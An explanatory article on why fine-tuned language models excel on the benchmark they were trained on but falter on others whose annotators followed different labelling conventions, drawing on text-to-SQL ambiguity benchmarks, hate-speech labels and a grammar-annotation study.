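# Why fine-tuned language models can excel on their own benchmark and fail on others with different annotation conventions

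## Fine-tuning, benchmarks and annotation conventions

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of one task, such as marking the names in a news story or turning a question into a database query. Developers usually judge the result on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of inputs with recorded correct answers and a scoring rule. A fine-tuned model often does very well on the benchmark that supplied its training examples but no better than before fine-tuning on another benchmark for the same task. This is partly because groups that collect examples of the same task rarely agree on every detail of what a correct answer is, and a model trained on one group's examples learns that group's rules along with the task.

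### Benchmarks and scores

To build a benchmark, researchers gather texts and have annotators attach an answer, or label, to each. The annotators may be experts, crowd workers or language models. The researchers then split the labeled examples at random into a training set and a test set. UMBC's *478 ML Tools*, a set of university course slides, gives the standard procedure, which is to put perhaps 90% of the examples in the training set and the other 10% in the test set, then train the model on the first and measure its performance on the second.

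Holding back the test examples stops a model from scoring well by memorising answers, but it can still score well by learning labelling habits shared by the training and test sets. Both sets come from the same texts, annotators and instructions, so a habit that runs through the training set also appears in the test set, and a model that has learned it scores higher. Testing on held-back examples from the same benchmark is called in-domain testing. Out-of-domain testing uses a different benchmark for the same task, whose makers may have had other labelling habits.

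Many of the scores in this field are precision, recall and F1. If a news story contains ten names, a model might mark eight stretches of text and get six of them right. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of the right answers that the model found, here 6 of 10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%. Where a task has several labels, researchers often compute F1 for each label and average the results to get macro-F1. Under exact matching, a small disagreement about boundaries counts as two errors. If a model marks "Weston" where the recorded answer is "Mr. Weston", it has both given a wrong answer and missed the right one.

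### Training on examples, and prompting

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. This training alone doesn't make the model good at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and might continue with another question of the same sort.

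From here on, "fine-tuning" means supervised fine-tuning unless stated otherwise. It continues a model's training on inputs paired with correct answers. For each example, the training program gives the model the input and computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the recorded answer. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that answer slightly more probable. The program usually goes through the whole set of examples more than once. As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* (2025) points out, this is the same next-token training as before, on different text. The recorded answers are the only guide to what is correct, so the model also learns whatever rules the annotators followed. The base model is the model before fine-tuning, even if its developers had already taught it to follow instructions.

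The alternative to fine-tuning is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and write a prompt. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without worked examples, while a few-shot prompt adds a handful. Prompting is quick and lets the same model serve many tasks, but a prompt can convey only the rules its writer knows about and thinks to include.

Fine-tuning a model on one benchmark doesn't always make it worse on others. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b on 2,000 to 6,000 examples from one dataset per task, then tested it on other datasets. The fine-tuned models did worse than the base model out of domain at summarising articles and writing questions. The best fine-tuned models roughly matched the base model at sentiment classification, and fine-tuned models beat it at two other classification tasks.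 Yang and colleagues suspect that a short, fixed list of possible labels transfers more easily than free text. Llama-2 is now an old model, but the mixed results are a reason to look at each task separately.

### What an annotation convention is

An annotation convention is a rule, written or unwritten, by which a dataset's makers decide what counts as the correct answer and how to record it. Four examples:

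- How many answers may a question have? Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, imagine a request for "inactive people" in a database that lists each person as active, not active or suspended. Suspended people may or may not belong in the result. Common benchmarks store one query as correct, while datasets built around ambiguous questions store several, and models trained on one of those have failed on another.
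- Where does a name begin and end? The rules that Amalyy and Labatut (2024) wrote in *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties*, for marking characters in novels, include the title in "Mr. Weston". Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024), in *Annotation Errors and NER*, stripped titles such as "Dr." and "Minister" from people's names when they corrected OntoNotes, a large English corpus.
- How harsh must a text be to count as hateful? The makers of HateXplain, a set of social media posts, sorted them into hateful, offensive and normal. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, counted the offensive posts as not hateful, which left 31% of their test posts hateful. Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, counted them as hateful and got 59%.
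- Which columns should a query return? For "What is the first name of the oldest person?", Renggli and colleagues accept a query that returns the name and one that returns the name with the age as equally plausible. The scoring script of the benchmark Spider 2.0-Snow tolerates the extra column and that of BIRD does not, according to *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025).

These choices are all reasonable, and the best one depends on the purpose of the annotation. Amalvy and Labatut keep titles because they want to map the relations between characters, and a title can distinguish a wife from her husband or reveal a character's gender.

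A dataset's conventions are often hard for outsiders to see. In one hate-speech dataset, the label "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, which the name doesn't suggest. Written guidelines are not a reliable guide either, because annotators depart from them. Under the OntoNotes guidelines, annotators should mark only "US" in "the US", yet Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala found "the" inside the marked name in many places. They also found plain errors, such as the word "interesting" labelled as a country or similar place. Their corrections affected close to 10% of the sentences. The dataset's makers would immediately reject such errors, unlike conventions, but training pushes the model towards both in the same way.

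An annotation artifact, unlike a convention, is an accidental pattern in the examples that predicts the label without being part of what the label means. The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) recounts that in popular datasets for this task, negation words appear disproportionately often in the contradicting sentences, and models can often find the right label without reading the first sentence. Rewriting an example can distinguish an artifact from a convention. If the negation is removed but the logical relation is kept, the correct label stays the same, so the negation was an artifact. Rewriting cannot settle whether "Mr." belongs to a name, because the correct label depends on what the dataset's makers decided.

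Annotation artifacts and annotation conventions can both inflate a model's in-domain score, and what the model learns from either can fail to carry over to other datasets. A model that relies on an artifact has misunderstood something about the task, whereas a model that follows its training set's convention on another dataset may have given an answer that the training set's annotators would have marked correct.

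### Two kinds of shift

Two benchmarks can differ in their inputs or in their labelling rules. Input shift is a change in the texts, databases or topics with the labelling rules held fixed, as when a model trained to mark names in news is tested on novels under the same guidelines. It changes p(x), how often each input x occurs, but not p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input. Convention shift is a change in the labelling rules with the inputs held fixed, so it changes p(y|x) but not p(x).

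An older name for input shift is "covariate shift". Convention shift is one form of what the literature calls "concept shift", which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates with the different words for soft drinks across the United States. The 2022 review calls concept shift "label shift", but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses that term for a change in how common each label is.

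HateXplain shows convention shift almost in isolation, because the posts stay the same while the labelling rule changes. The test set used by Paschalides and colleagues contains 594 hateful, 548 offensive and 782 normal posts. A detector that perfectly followed the broader rule of Dang and colleagues, which covers both hateful and offensive posts, would flag 1,142 of them. Scored by the narrower rule, which counts only hateful posts, it would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 52%, giving an F1 of 68%. The 2022 review points out that when training and test data give the same text opposite labels, nobody can say which answer would count as good generalisation.

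Benchmarks usually differ from one another in more than one way. Paschalides and colleagues trained classifiers on one hate-speech dataset and tested them on others, where macro-F1 fell by up to 54 points. They warn that such a loss can't be attributed to different definitions of hate alone, because the datasets also differ in language, choice of texts and annotation practice.

### Why people fine-tune

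Fine-tuning can tie a model to one set of rules, which is often what the people paying for it want. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 46 test sets from 23 published papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a commercial model that needs no training and returns a probability for every permitted answer. With a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had trained on the dataset's own labels. Šuppa and Kopčan judged that an unstated convention was the main cause of 18 of the 34 shortfalls. On 13 tasks, they then used 500 labelled examples, plus a further set for choosing among candidates, to fine-tune an open model with 27 billion parameters and to improve Jev's prompts automatically. Fine-tuning closed a median 97% of the gap to the paper's method, and the improved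 prompts closed a median 72%.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) likewise attributes low zero-shot scores more to mismatched conventions than to missing knowledge. However, the direct evidence is weaker than the count of 18 suggests. A language model drafted those causes, and one author checked them. When Šuppa and Kopčan added sentences stating the conventions to the basic prompts, scores rose by 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the fully improved prompts, so the written rules recovered some, but not much, of what models had learned from the labels.

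The commercial case is clearest in an October 2026 study from the tutoring company Preply. Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026), in *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, wanted a model that reads what a learner said in an English lesson and finds each use of 34 grammar concepts. For each use it must copy out the exact stretch of words concerned, the span, and judge whether the learner got it right. The company's pilot prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 3,810 tokens of definitions, edge cases and examples. That worked but cost too much to offer to every learner. So they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model with 0.8 billion parameters, on about 187,000 labelled utterances, and cut its prompt to 375 tokens. They then compared the models on two benchmarks of their own, each labelled by two people with a third settling disagreements. The larger one has 2,977 utterances, nearly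 all containing a mistake. Its results, as precision / recall in per cent:

| What must match | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 84.9 / 74.3 | 89.7 / 86.6 | 0.2 / 4.1 | 93.5 / 91.6 |
| Concept and exact span | 73.2 / 64.0 | 79.0 / 76.3 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 87.0 / 85.3 |
| Concept, span and correctness | 67.0 / 58.7 | 75.0 / 72.4 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 82.6 / 80.9 |

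The small model scored highest on every measure, at about a sixteenth of GPT-5.4's running cost. The base model scored near zero, partly because its output was too malformed for the scoring program to read. The small model outperformed GPT-5.4 even though GPT-5.4 had produced the training labels. GPT-5.4 had then reviewed those labels with the help of grammar-checking software, a program had removed invalid spans, and the researchers had added synthetic examples of rare concepts and mistakes. When trained on GPT-5.4's unreviewed labels, the same small model reached a recall of only 40.9% on the strictest criterion.

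The fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in precision is 3.8 points when only the concept must match, and 8.1 points when the span must also match exactly. The lead doesn't grow further when the judgement of correctness must match too. Annotation conventions are likely to matter most for spans. For example, English grammar doesn't determine whether the present perfect in "she have lived here" begins at "she" or at "have".

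Celikik and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on 200 new learner-like utterances, which GPT-5.5 wrote and then labelled using different rules for where a span starts and stops. The model's F1 for concepts was 93.5%, close to the 92.6% it scored on the company's larger benchmark. Its F1 for exact spans fell from 87.6% to 62.9%, but the score barely changed when an overlap of half the span counted as a match. The evidence is weak because the test was small and machine-labelled, and the prompted models didn't take it, so it is unknown how they would have ranked against the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's win on the company's benchmark is still useful to Preply, which needs spans drawn its own way, but it is unclear what that win shows about the task itself.

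## Models trained on one set of ambiguous database questions and tested on another

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, fine-tuned a model separately on two benchmarks for turning English questions into database queries, then tested each version on both. Each version did very well on the benchmark it was trained on, but no better than the original model on the other.

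### AmbiQT and Ambrosia

A database stores information in tables, and a program retrieves it with a query, usually in the language SQL. For example, the query SELECT name FROM singer WHERE country = 'France' gets the names of French singers by taking the column "name" from the table "singer" and keeping only the rows where the country is France. A text-to-SQL model receives a question and the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns, and writes the query. The scoring program runs both the model's query and the benchmark's recorded query and compares the results, so the model's query can be correct without matching the recorded one word for word.

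AmbiQT and Ambrosia are two of the datasets built around ambiguous questions. Each question has a query for each reading, and the model has to find all the queries.

Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, made AmbiQT from Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. They kept Spider's questions and altered its databases. In 1,240 examples they replaced a column with two columns whose names ChatGPT had suggested as synonyms, and in 1,417 they did the same to a table. In 288 they copied a column into a second table, so that a query could either read it directly or join the two tables. In the last 101 they added a table of precomputed figures, such as the average weight of each type of pet, which a query could look up instead of calculating. Every question has two accepted queries. For example, one question asks for the name,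 country and age of all singers, oldest first, but the altered table has "artist_name" and "performer_name" instead of "name", so one accepted query returns the first column and the other returns the second.

Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, objected that copying and renaming tables makes databases unrealistic. For their own benchmark, Ambrosia, they used a language model to generate 846 new databases, each designed so that an ordinary question about it would be ambiguous. Ambrosia has 1,277 ambiguous questions of three types:

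- Scope (501 questions): it is unclear how a word such as "each" applies. "What treatment options do we have for each spa?" could be asking for the treatments that all the spas share, or for every spa's own list.
- Attachment (362 questions): it is unclear what a phrase modifies. In "List all banquet halls and conference rooms with a 200 person capacity", the capacity may apply to both kinds of room or only to the conference rooms.
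- Vagueness (414 questions): a word fits more than one column or table. "Where are the clinics located?" is vague because the database lists both a neighborhood and a city for each clinic.

People wrote all the questions. A program produced the queries for the scope and attachment questions from fixed templates, always two per question. People wrote the queries for the vagueness questions, nearly all of which have three. For example, the accepted answers to the clinic question are the neighborhood, the city, and the two together.

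The singer and clinic questions are ambiguous in the same way, since one word in each fits two columns. But Ambrosia requires a third query that returns both columns, and AmbiQT does not accept such a query. This difference in annotation convention affects the scores.

### How the number of answers affects the scores

Full coverage is the share of ambiguous questions for which a model gives all the accepted answers, and single coverage is the share for which it gives at least one. Extra wrong queries don't lower either score. Recall and precision, calculated here for each question, give partial credit.

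Suppose a model has learned from AmbiQT to give exactly two queries. For the clinic question, one query returns the neighborhood and the other returns the city. Both are correct, so its precision is 100%, but the question has three answers, so its recall is 2/3, or 67%. The model achieves single coverage on this question but not full coverage. If it did equally well on every three-answer question, its recall on them would be 67% and its full coverage 0%.

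The opposite habit lowers a model's scores much less. A model that gave three queries for the singer question, one for each column and one for both, would have full coverage and 100% recall, but its precision would fall to 67%.

### Training in both directions

In the first experiment, Saparina and Lapata used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that already followed instructions. They fine-tuned it on about 5,000 examples made by AmbiQT's method. For the reverse direction they divided Ambrosia afresh, using about 1,000 ambiguous and 2,000 unambiguous questions for training and 131 ambiguous ones for testing. None of the test databases appeared in the training set. They also trained a model on both benchmarks together. The results, as single / full coverage in per cent:

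| Llama 3.1 8B | Tested on AmbiQT | Tested on Ambrosia |
|---|---|---|
| Base, prompt without examples | 62.3 / 12.3 | 29.4 / 0.9 |
| Base, prompt with three examples | 44.3 / 10.9 | 35.7 / 1.3 |
| Fine-tuned on AmbiQT | 82.1 / 63.2 | 38.0 / 0.4 |
| Fine-tuned on Ambrosia | 56.1 / 10.2 | 77.1 / 66.4 |
| Fine-tuned on both | 81.0 / 63.1 | 83.2 / 69.5 |

The first three Ambrosia scores come from the original test set of about 1,000 ambiguous questions, and the last two from the smaller set of 131.

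Fine-tuning on AmbiQT raised full coverage on AmbiQT by 51 points but left it near zero on Ambrosia. Fine-tuning on Ambrosia produced full coverage of 66.4% on Ambrosia, while full coverage on AmbiQT fell from 12.3% to 10.2%.

The fall from 0.9% to 0.4% on Ambrosia is too small to show that training on AmbiQT did harm. It amounts to about five questions in a single training run, and the base model's score was already close to zero. By other measures, the fine-tuned model did slightly better on Ambrosia than the base model. It found at least one accepted answer more often, and its score on unambiguous questions rose from 35.9% to 44.5%.

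In a variant of the experiment, fine-tuning on one dataset did lower the score on the other. Saparina and Lapata had Llama write out each reading of a question in English, then had a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, turn each reading into SQL without further training. When prompted to list every possible reading, the base Llama achieved full coverage of 26.0% on AmbiQT and 16.9% on Ambrosia. Fine-tuning Llama on AmbiQT's readings raised the AmbiQT score to 61.2% but cut the Ambrosia score to 0.3%. Fine-tuning on Ambrosia's readings raised the Ambrosia score to 38.9%, on the smaller test set, and cut the AmbiQT score to 4.1%.

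Part of that loss may come from the fine-tuned models listing fewer readings. The base model was prompted to be thorough, and a long list helps because coverage scores don't penalise wrong guesses. The training examples had two or three readings per question at most, so the fine-tuned models may have learned from the labels to stop there.

### A newer small model against much larger ones

In a later study, Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, on Ambrosia. They repeated the ambiguous training questions until these outnumbered the unambiguous ones three to one. For comparison they prompted the base model and several larger ones to give up to five readings of each question, with a query for each. Scores are in per cent:

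| Model | Ambrosia, full coverage | AmbiQT, full coverage | AmbiQT, recall | AmbiQT, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 3.8 | 9.3 | 20.5 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned on Ambrosia | 58.8 | 9.1 | 32.9 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 18.3 | 38.2 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, prompted | 16.0 | – | – | – |

The fine-tuned Qwen3 model fully covered 77 of Ambrosia's 131 questions, up from 5 before fine-tuning. It beat GPT-5.4 by 43 points and a Qwen3 model almost 60 times its size by 40 points. On AmbiQT, it did no better than before fine-tuning and finished 29 points behind the larger Qwen3. Someone choosing between the two Qwen3 models would therefore pick a different one depending on the benchmark.

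Other models besides Qwen3 also improved on Ambrosia after fine-tuning on it. Full coverage rose from 2.3% to 50.4% for Google's Gemma 3 4B and from 2.3% to 64.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

GPT-5.4 scored low mainly because it usually left out some readings of an ambiguous question unless asked for them. It could write most of the queries. Each unambiguous question in Ambrosia spells out one reading of an ambiguous one, and GPT-5.4 answered 82% of these correctly. More reasoning helped only a little, raising full coverage from 8.4% at low effort to 16.0% at high effort. Older models had the same weakness. When Saparina and Lapata first tested models on Ambrosia in 2024, the best one, Llama 3 70B, had a full coverage of 1.9%. When it found an answer to an attachment question, it nearly always applied the modifier to both nouns.

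Newer models still tend to give one reading. In November 2026, *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma) tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two GPT-6 models (Sol and Luna) on 120 of Ambrosia's ambiguous questions. Even when a model could correctly answer every unambiguous version of a question, it gave all the readings only 12% to 28% of the time. These percentages cover a favourable subset of questions, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.4's 16.0%.

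Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Probing Ambiguity*, where a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave all the accepted answers for 59.0% of Ambrosia's questions. But 309 of the 440 questions in their test set were unambiguous. A model that answered all of those correctly and never fully covered an ambiguous question would score 70%.

### What carried over to AmbiQT

Although full coverage on AmbiQT didn't improve, fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on Ambrosia raised its recall there from 20.5% to 32.9% and its precision from 27.2% to 51.4%. Because every AmbiQT question has two accepted answers, it is possible to work out what changed. Recall is half of the average number of accepted answers found per question, which gives:

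single coverage = 2 × recall − full coverage

The base model found at least one accepted answer for 31.7% of the questions (2 × 20.5 − 9.3), and the fine-tuned model did so for 56.7% (2 × 32.9 − 9.1). That is a gain of 25 percentage points, but the fine-tuned model found both answers no more often than the base model. Training on Ambrosia had made it better at producing one correct query for an unfamiliar database, but not at giving the second reading.

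Some of that improvement may have come from fine-tuning teaching the model the required output format. The base Qwen3 4B answered only 22.0% of Ambrosia's unambiguous questions correctly when the prompt asked for readings and queries, but 58.3% when the prompt asked for queries alone. It could evidently write many more correct queries than it did with the first prompt.

Llama 3.1 8B started higher on AmbiQT and did not improve there after training on Ambrosia. Its single coverage fell from 62.3% to 56.1%. The two fine-tuned models scored almost the same, giving at least one accepted answer for about 56% of AmbiQT's questions and both accepted answers for about 10%.

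### Possible causes

Saparina and Lapata think the model fine-tuned on Ambrosia had learned the benchmark's typical database structures and query templates instead of how to recognise ambiguity. Ambrosia's design makes this plausible. All its scope questions share one database layout and one set of query templates, and its attachment questions use only four layouts. The test databases are new to the model, but they follow the same layouts. For example, if one table links spas to treatments, a model could learn to write one query that lists every spa with its treatments and another that finds the treatments common to all spas, regardless of what the question means.

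An even simpler shortcut works for most of AmbiQT. A model can find two columns or tables with similar names, write a query using one, then write it again using the other. This can't produce the two queries a scope question needs, because those differ in structure.

Learned SQL templates can't fully explain these results, though. In the variant where Llama wrote readings in English, a model trained on neither benchmark wrote the SQL, yet full coverage on the other benchmark still fell sharply. After training on Ambrosia's readings, Llama's full coverage on AmbiQT fell from the base model's 26.0% to 4.1%, while its single coverage barely changed, from 81.8% to 81.9%. Llama could still state one usable reading for about four questions out of five, but training had changed which readings it listed, or how many.

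The number of answers alone could explain only part of the failure. About a third of Ambrosia's ambiguous questions have three accepted answers. A model that always gave two would fail on all of those, but it could still reach full coverage on the scope and attachment questions, which make up the other 68%. However, AmbiQT has no scope or attachment questions. The only ambiguity type that the two benchmarks share is vagueness, where Ambrosia nearly always requires a third answer. A model that had perfectly learned only AmbiQT's ambiguity types and its two-answer rule would therefore score close to zero on Ambrosia. The 0.4% result is about what one would expect from such a model, so it is weak evidence that the model's database skills had got worse.

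The number of answers can't explain why models trained on Ambrosia fail on AmbiQT, because a third query doesn't reduce full coverage there. Unfamiliar ambiguity types can't explain most of the failure either, because ambiguous columns and tables make up 87% of AmbiQT's original examples and the models had seen hundreds of vague questions in training. The remaining possible explanations include AmbiQT's more complex databases and the wording of its questions. Another is that "artist_name" and "performer_name" look like two labels for the same thing, whereas a neighborhood and a city are plainly different, so a model trained on Ambrosia might write only one query.

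The two benchmarks differ in their databases, their ambiguity types and the number of answers they require, so testing across them combines input shift and convention shift. Because Saparina and Lapata didn't vary these differences one at a time, their results can't show how much each contributed.

### Conventions within a single query

Ambrosia also has conventions about how to write the query once the reading is settled. Saparina and Lapata gave Qwen2.5-Coder 32B the benchmark's own English readings, so that it only had to translate each one into SQL, but full coverage was only 49.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on Ambrosia's queries, reached 66.4% even though it had to work out the readings for itself. The comparison is rough because the test sets were different, but it suggests that fine-tuning taught Llama something about writing the accepted queries that the readings don't convey. Saparina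 and Lapata similarly suggest that the untrained SQL writer in their own pipeline may not have captured "dataset-specific conventions".

Yin and colleagues give examples of such conventions. For "List all lobbies or terraces that can accommodate 500 people", the accepted query selects venues with a size of exactly 500. Their system selected those with a size of at least 500, which is probably what someone booking a venue would want, and got no credit. For another question, about the salary range of female laboratory technicians and research scientists, the accepted query returns only the salary range. Their system lost credit for adding a column that showed which job each range belonged to.

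Later models also have trouble matching Ambrosia's queries. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let models talk to a simulated user who corrected any wrong assumption about the intended reading. After these corrections, GPT-5.4 produced the accepted result in 66.2% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 53.5%. Some of the failures must be ordinary mistakes, and the study doesn't separate those from failures caused by unfamiliar conventions.

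Spider, the source of AmbiQT's questions, also has inconsistent unwritten conventions. Xu and colleagues looked at questions that ask for an extreme value, such as the tallest or the cheapest, without saying how to handle ties. For questions written for Spider, the recorded query usually returns a single row. But Spider also includes questions about geography and restaurants from older datasets, and only 21 of 247 recorded queries for those return a single row. A model that has learned either convention will be marked wrong on many questions from the other group.

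These differences don't prevent one model from doing well on both AmbiQT and Ambrosia. When Saparina and Lapata fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the two together, its full coverage was 63.1% on AmbiQT and 69.5% on Ambrosia, about the same as or slightly better than the models trained on each alone. It evidently learned both sets of conventions, perhaps because the databases look different enough to indicate which set applies. But the model was trained on examples from both benchmarks, so the result doesn't show whether it would recognise ambiguity in a third. Saparina and Lapata got much better results on AmbiQT when they trained Qwen3 4B on the same Ambrosia examples by reinforcement learning, so a model can learn something more general from those examples.

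## How training on labels teaches a model the labelling rules

AmbiQT and Ambrosia differ in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of the labelling rules from their scores. That effect is easier to see if we work out what fine-tuning does when two datasets differ only in their rules.

### What fine-tuning minimises

Let x be an input, such as a post or a news story, and y its recorded answer. Let g be the dataset's annotation convention, meaning the rules its annotators follow in practice, even where these differ from the guidelines. Then p(y | x, g) is the probability that an annotator following g gives the answer y to x. We use a probability because annotators disagree and make mistakes.

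Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, give the standard formula, which amounts to this:

loss = average of −log π(y | x) over the training examples

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded answer, so the loss falls as that probability rises. The loss is called the cross-entropy loss.

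Suppose the annotators of some novels include the title in nine out of ten names like "Mr. Weston". A model's average loss on those names is lowest, at 0.33, when it gives the version with the title a probability of 90%, the same as the annotators' own rate. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 50%. At 99% it is 0.47, because the one name in ten labelled without its title adds a very large loss.

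The same is true of any input. Averaged over many examples, the loss has two parts:

expected loss = entropy of p(y | x, g_source) + divergence of π(y | x) from p(y | x, g_source)

The entropy measures how much the annotators disagree, and no change to the model can reduce it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' and is zero only when the two match. Fine-tuning on a source dataset (the one that supplies the training examples) therefore pushes the model towards p(y | x, g_source). The formula contains no separate term for the task.

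Real training stops short of this limit because the examples are finite and the program goes through them only a few times. The argument also applies only to inputs like those in the training set. A fine-tuned model can still follow a convention more strictly than the annotators did, because most programs take the model's most probable answer. If the annotators followed a habit nine times in ten, the model follows it every time.

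A base model is in a different position. It has probably met many conventions in its earlier training, and if the prompt doesn't indicate which one applies, the best it can do is to average over them:

p(y | x) = sum over g of p(g | x) × p(y | x, g)

Such a model will probably confuse labels that only the guidelines separate. Šuppa and Kopčan used this confusion as one sign that an unstated convention had caused Jev's shortfalls. Assigning the causes took some judgement, and the author who checked the 34 drafted causes kept 27.

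### A rule that never varies

Within one dataset, g is the same for every example. If a post is labelled hateful, we know that these annotators, following these rules, called it hateful. The dataset doesn't include the same post labelled under different rules, so we can't tell which part of that judgement other annotators would share. A model that has learned "what hate is" therefore has the same loss as one that has learned "what this group records as hate".

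Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a benchmark of very simple cases of this problem. For example, "The researcher is in the museum" might have the label X and "The bear is in the meadow" the label Y. X could mean that the sentence mentions a human, or that it mentions an indoor place. Both rules fit, and only a further example such as "The bear is in the museum" would show which one is right. Given two examples like these and no statement of the rule, people and many of the models got about half of the new sentences right. People did much better when one of the two possible rules concerned negation. They picked out the negation every time, though nothing in the examples favoured it.

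This is a case of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that score about equally well on held-back examples from the same source. Those models can behave very differently on other data. They took five copies of BERT, an early Google language model, that differed only in the random numbers used in their initial training. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MultiNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, again changing only the random numbers. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MultiNLI's standard test, but their scores varied far more on tests designed to defeat shortcuts.

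One of those tests, HANS, contains sentence pairs that share most of their words although one sentence doesn't follow from the other. In MultiNLI, shared words are a good sign that it does follow. The rank correlation between models' MultiNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, so MultiNLI scores would have been almost useless for picking the best model on HANS.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use, in which the model that performs best in-domain is bound to fail elsewhere. Annotation conventions can cause either problem. If the source dataset contains many borderline posts, its labels determine how a well-trained model treats them, and every training run should fail in the same way on a dataset with the opposite rule. But AmbiQT contains no questions with an ambiguous "each", so its labels don't determine how many queries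 such a question needs, and two training runs might give different answers. Repeating the training with different random seeds can help tell the two problems apart, although a bias already present in the base model could also make every run fail in the same way.

Could a fine-tuned model at least switch to another convention when the prompt states it? The loss doesn't rule this out. A model that reads the rule in the prompt and a model that ignores it do equally well on training examples in which the rule is always the same. Lin and colleagues tested which of the two fine-tuning produces, using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on prompts that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then changed the names in the prompt, for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4. They also ran a version in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring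 program accepted only the old ones. Success rates for the Qwen model, in per cent:

| Training examples | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Numbers in the prompt, scored by the old names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same names throughout | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Names vary and the prompt states them | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 0 |

The model in the first row solved nearly all the puzzles but wrote the moves in the old vocabulary, although the prompt gave the new one. Early in training it had mostly used the names in the prompt, but it lost this ability as training went on. The model in the second row was trained on examples that each used random words for the moves, so it could lower its loss only by using the names in the prompt.

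A card game gave less uniform results. The models had to reach 24 with four cards, and jacks, queens and kings always counted as 10 in training. When the prompt made them worth 5, Llama's success rate fell from 71% to zero, but it was 68% when the scoring program kept the old value. Qwen still succeeded 23% of the time under the new value and almost never under the old one, so it didn't fail simply because it kept using the training rule. Both games also have far simpler rules than a labelling guideline. Still, the Sokoban result isolates the mechanism almost completely, since the puzzles stayed the same and only the recording rule changed.

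### Splitting the drop in two

Suppose a model scores well on its source dataset and worse on a target dataset for the same task. Let S(texts, rules) be its score on one dataset's texts when the correct answers come from one dataset's rules. Now imagine that the source's annotators also labelled the target's texts. Adding and subtracting the model's score against those labels gives:

S(source texts, source rules) − S(target texts, target rules)

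= [S(source texts, source rules) − S(target texts, source rules)]

+ [S(target texts, source rules) − S(target texts, target rules)]

Only the texts change in the first bracket, so it is the part of the drop due to input shift. Only the rules change in the second, so it is the part due to convention shift. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) give the same split for prediction models in general, in terms of average loss, in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*

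A model that had learned the source's rules perfectly would give the source's answer to every text in either dataset, so the first bracket would be 100 − 100 = 0. In the second bracket, its score on the target would be the rate at which the two conventions agree on the target's texts, because it would be right exactly when they give the same answer. In the HateXplain case described earlier, the narrow and broad definitions of hate disagree on the 548 offensive posts out of 1,924, so a model that follows either definition perfectly has an accuracy of 72% under the other.

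If a model departs from the source's rules on 3% of the target's texts, its score on the target must be within 3 points of the agreement rate. Once a model follows the source's rules closely, more training on the same labels can hardly raise that score.

The remedy depends on which bracket is larger. When the change in inputs is to blame, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, suggest reweighting the training examples or collecting examples of the unfamiliar inputs. When the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the old labels may be of little use and new ones may be needed.

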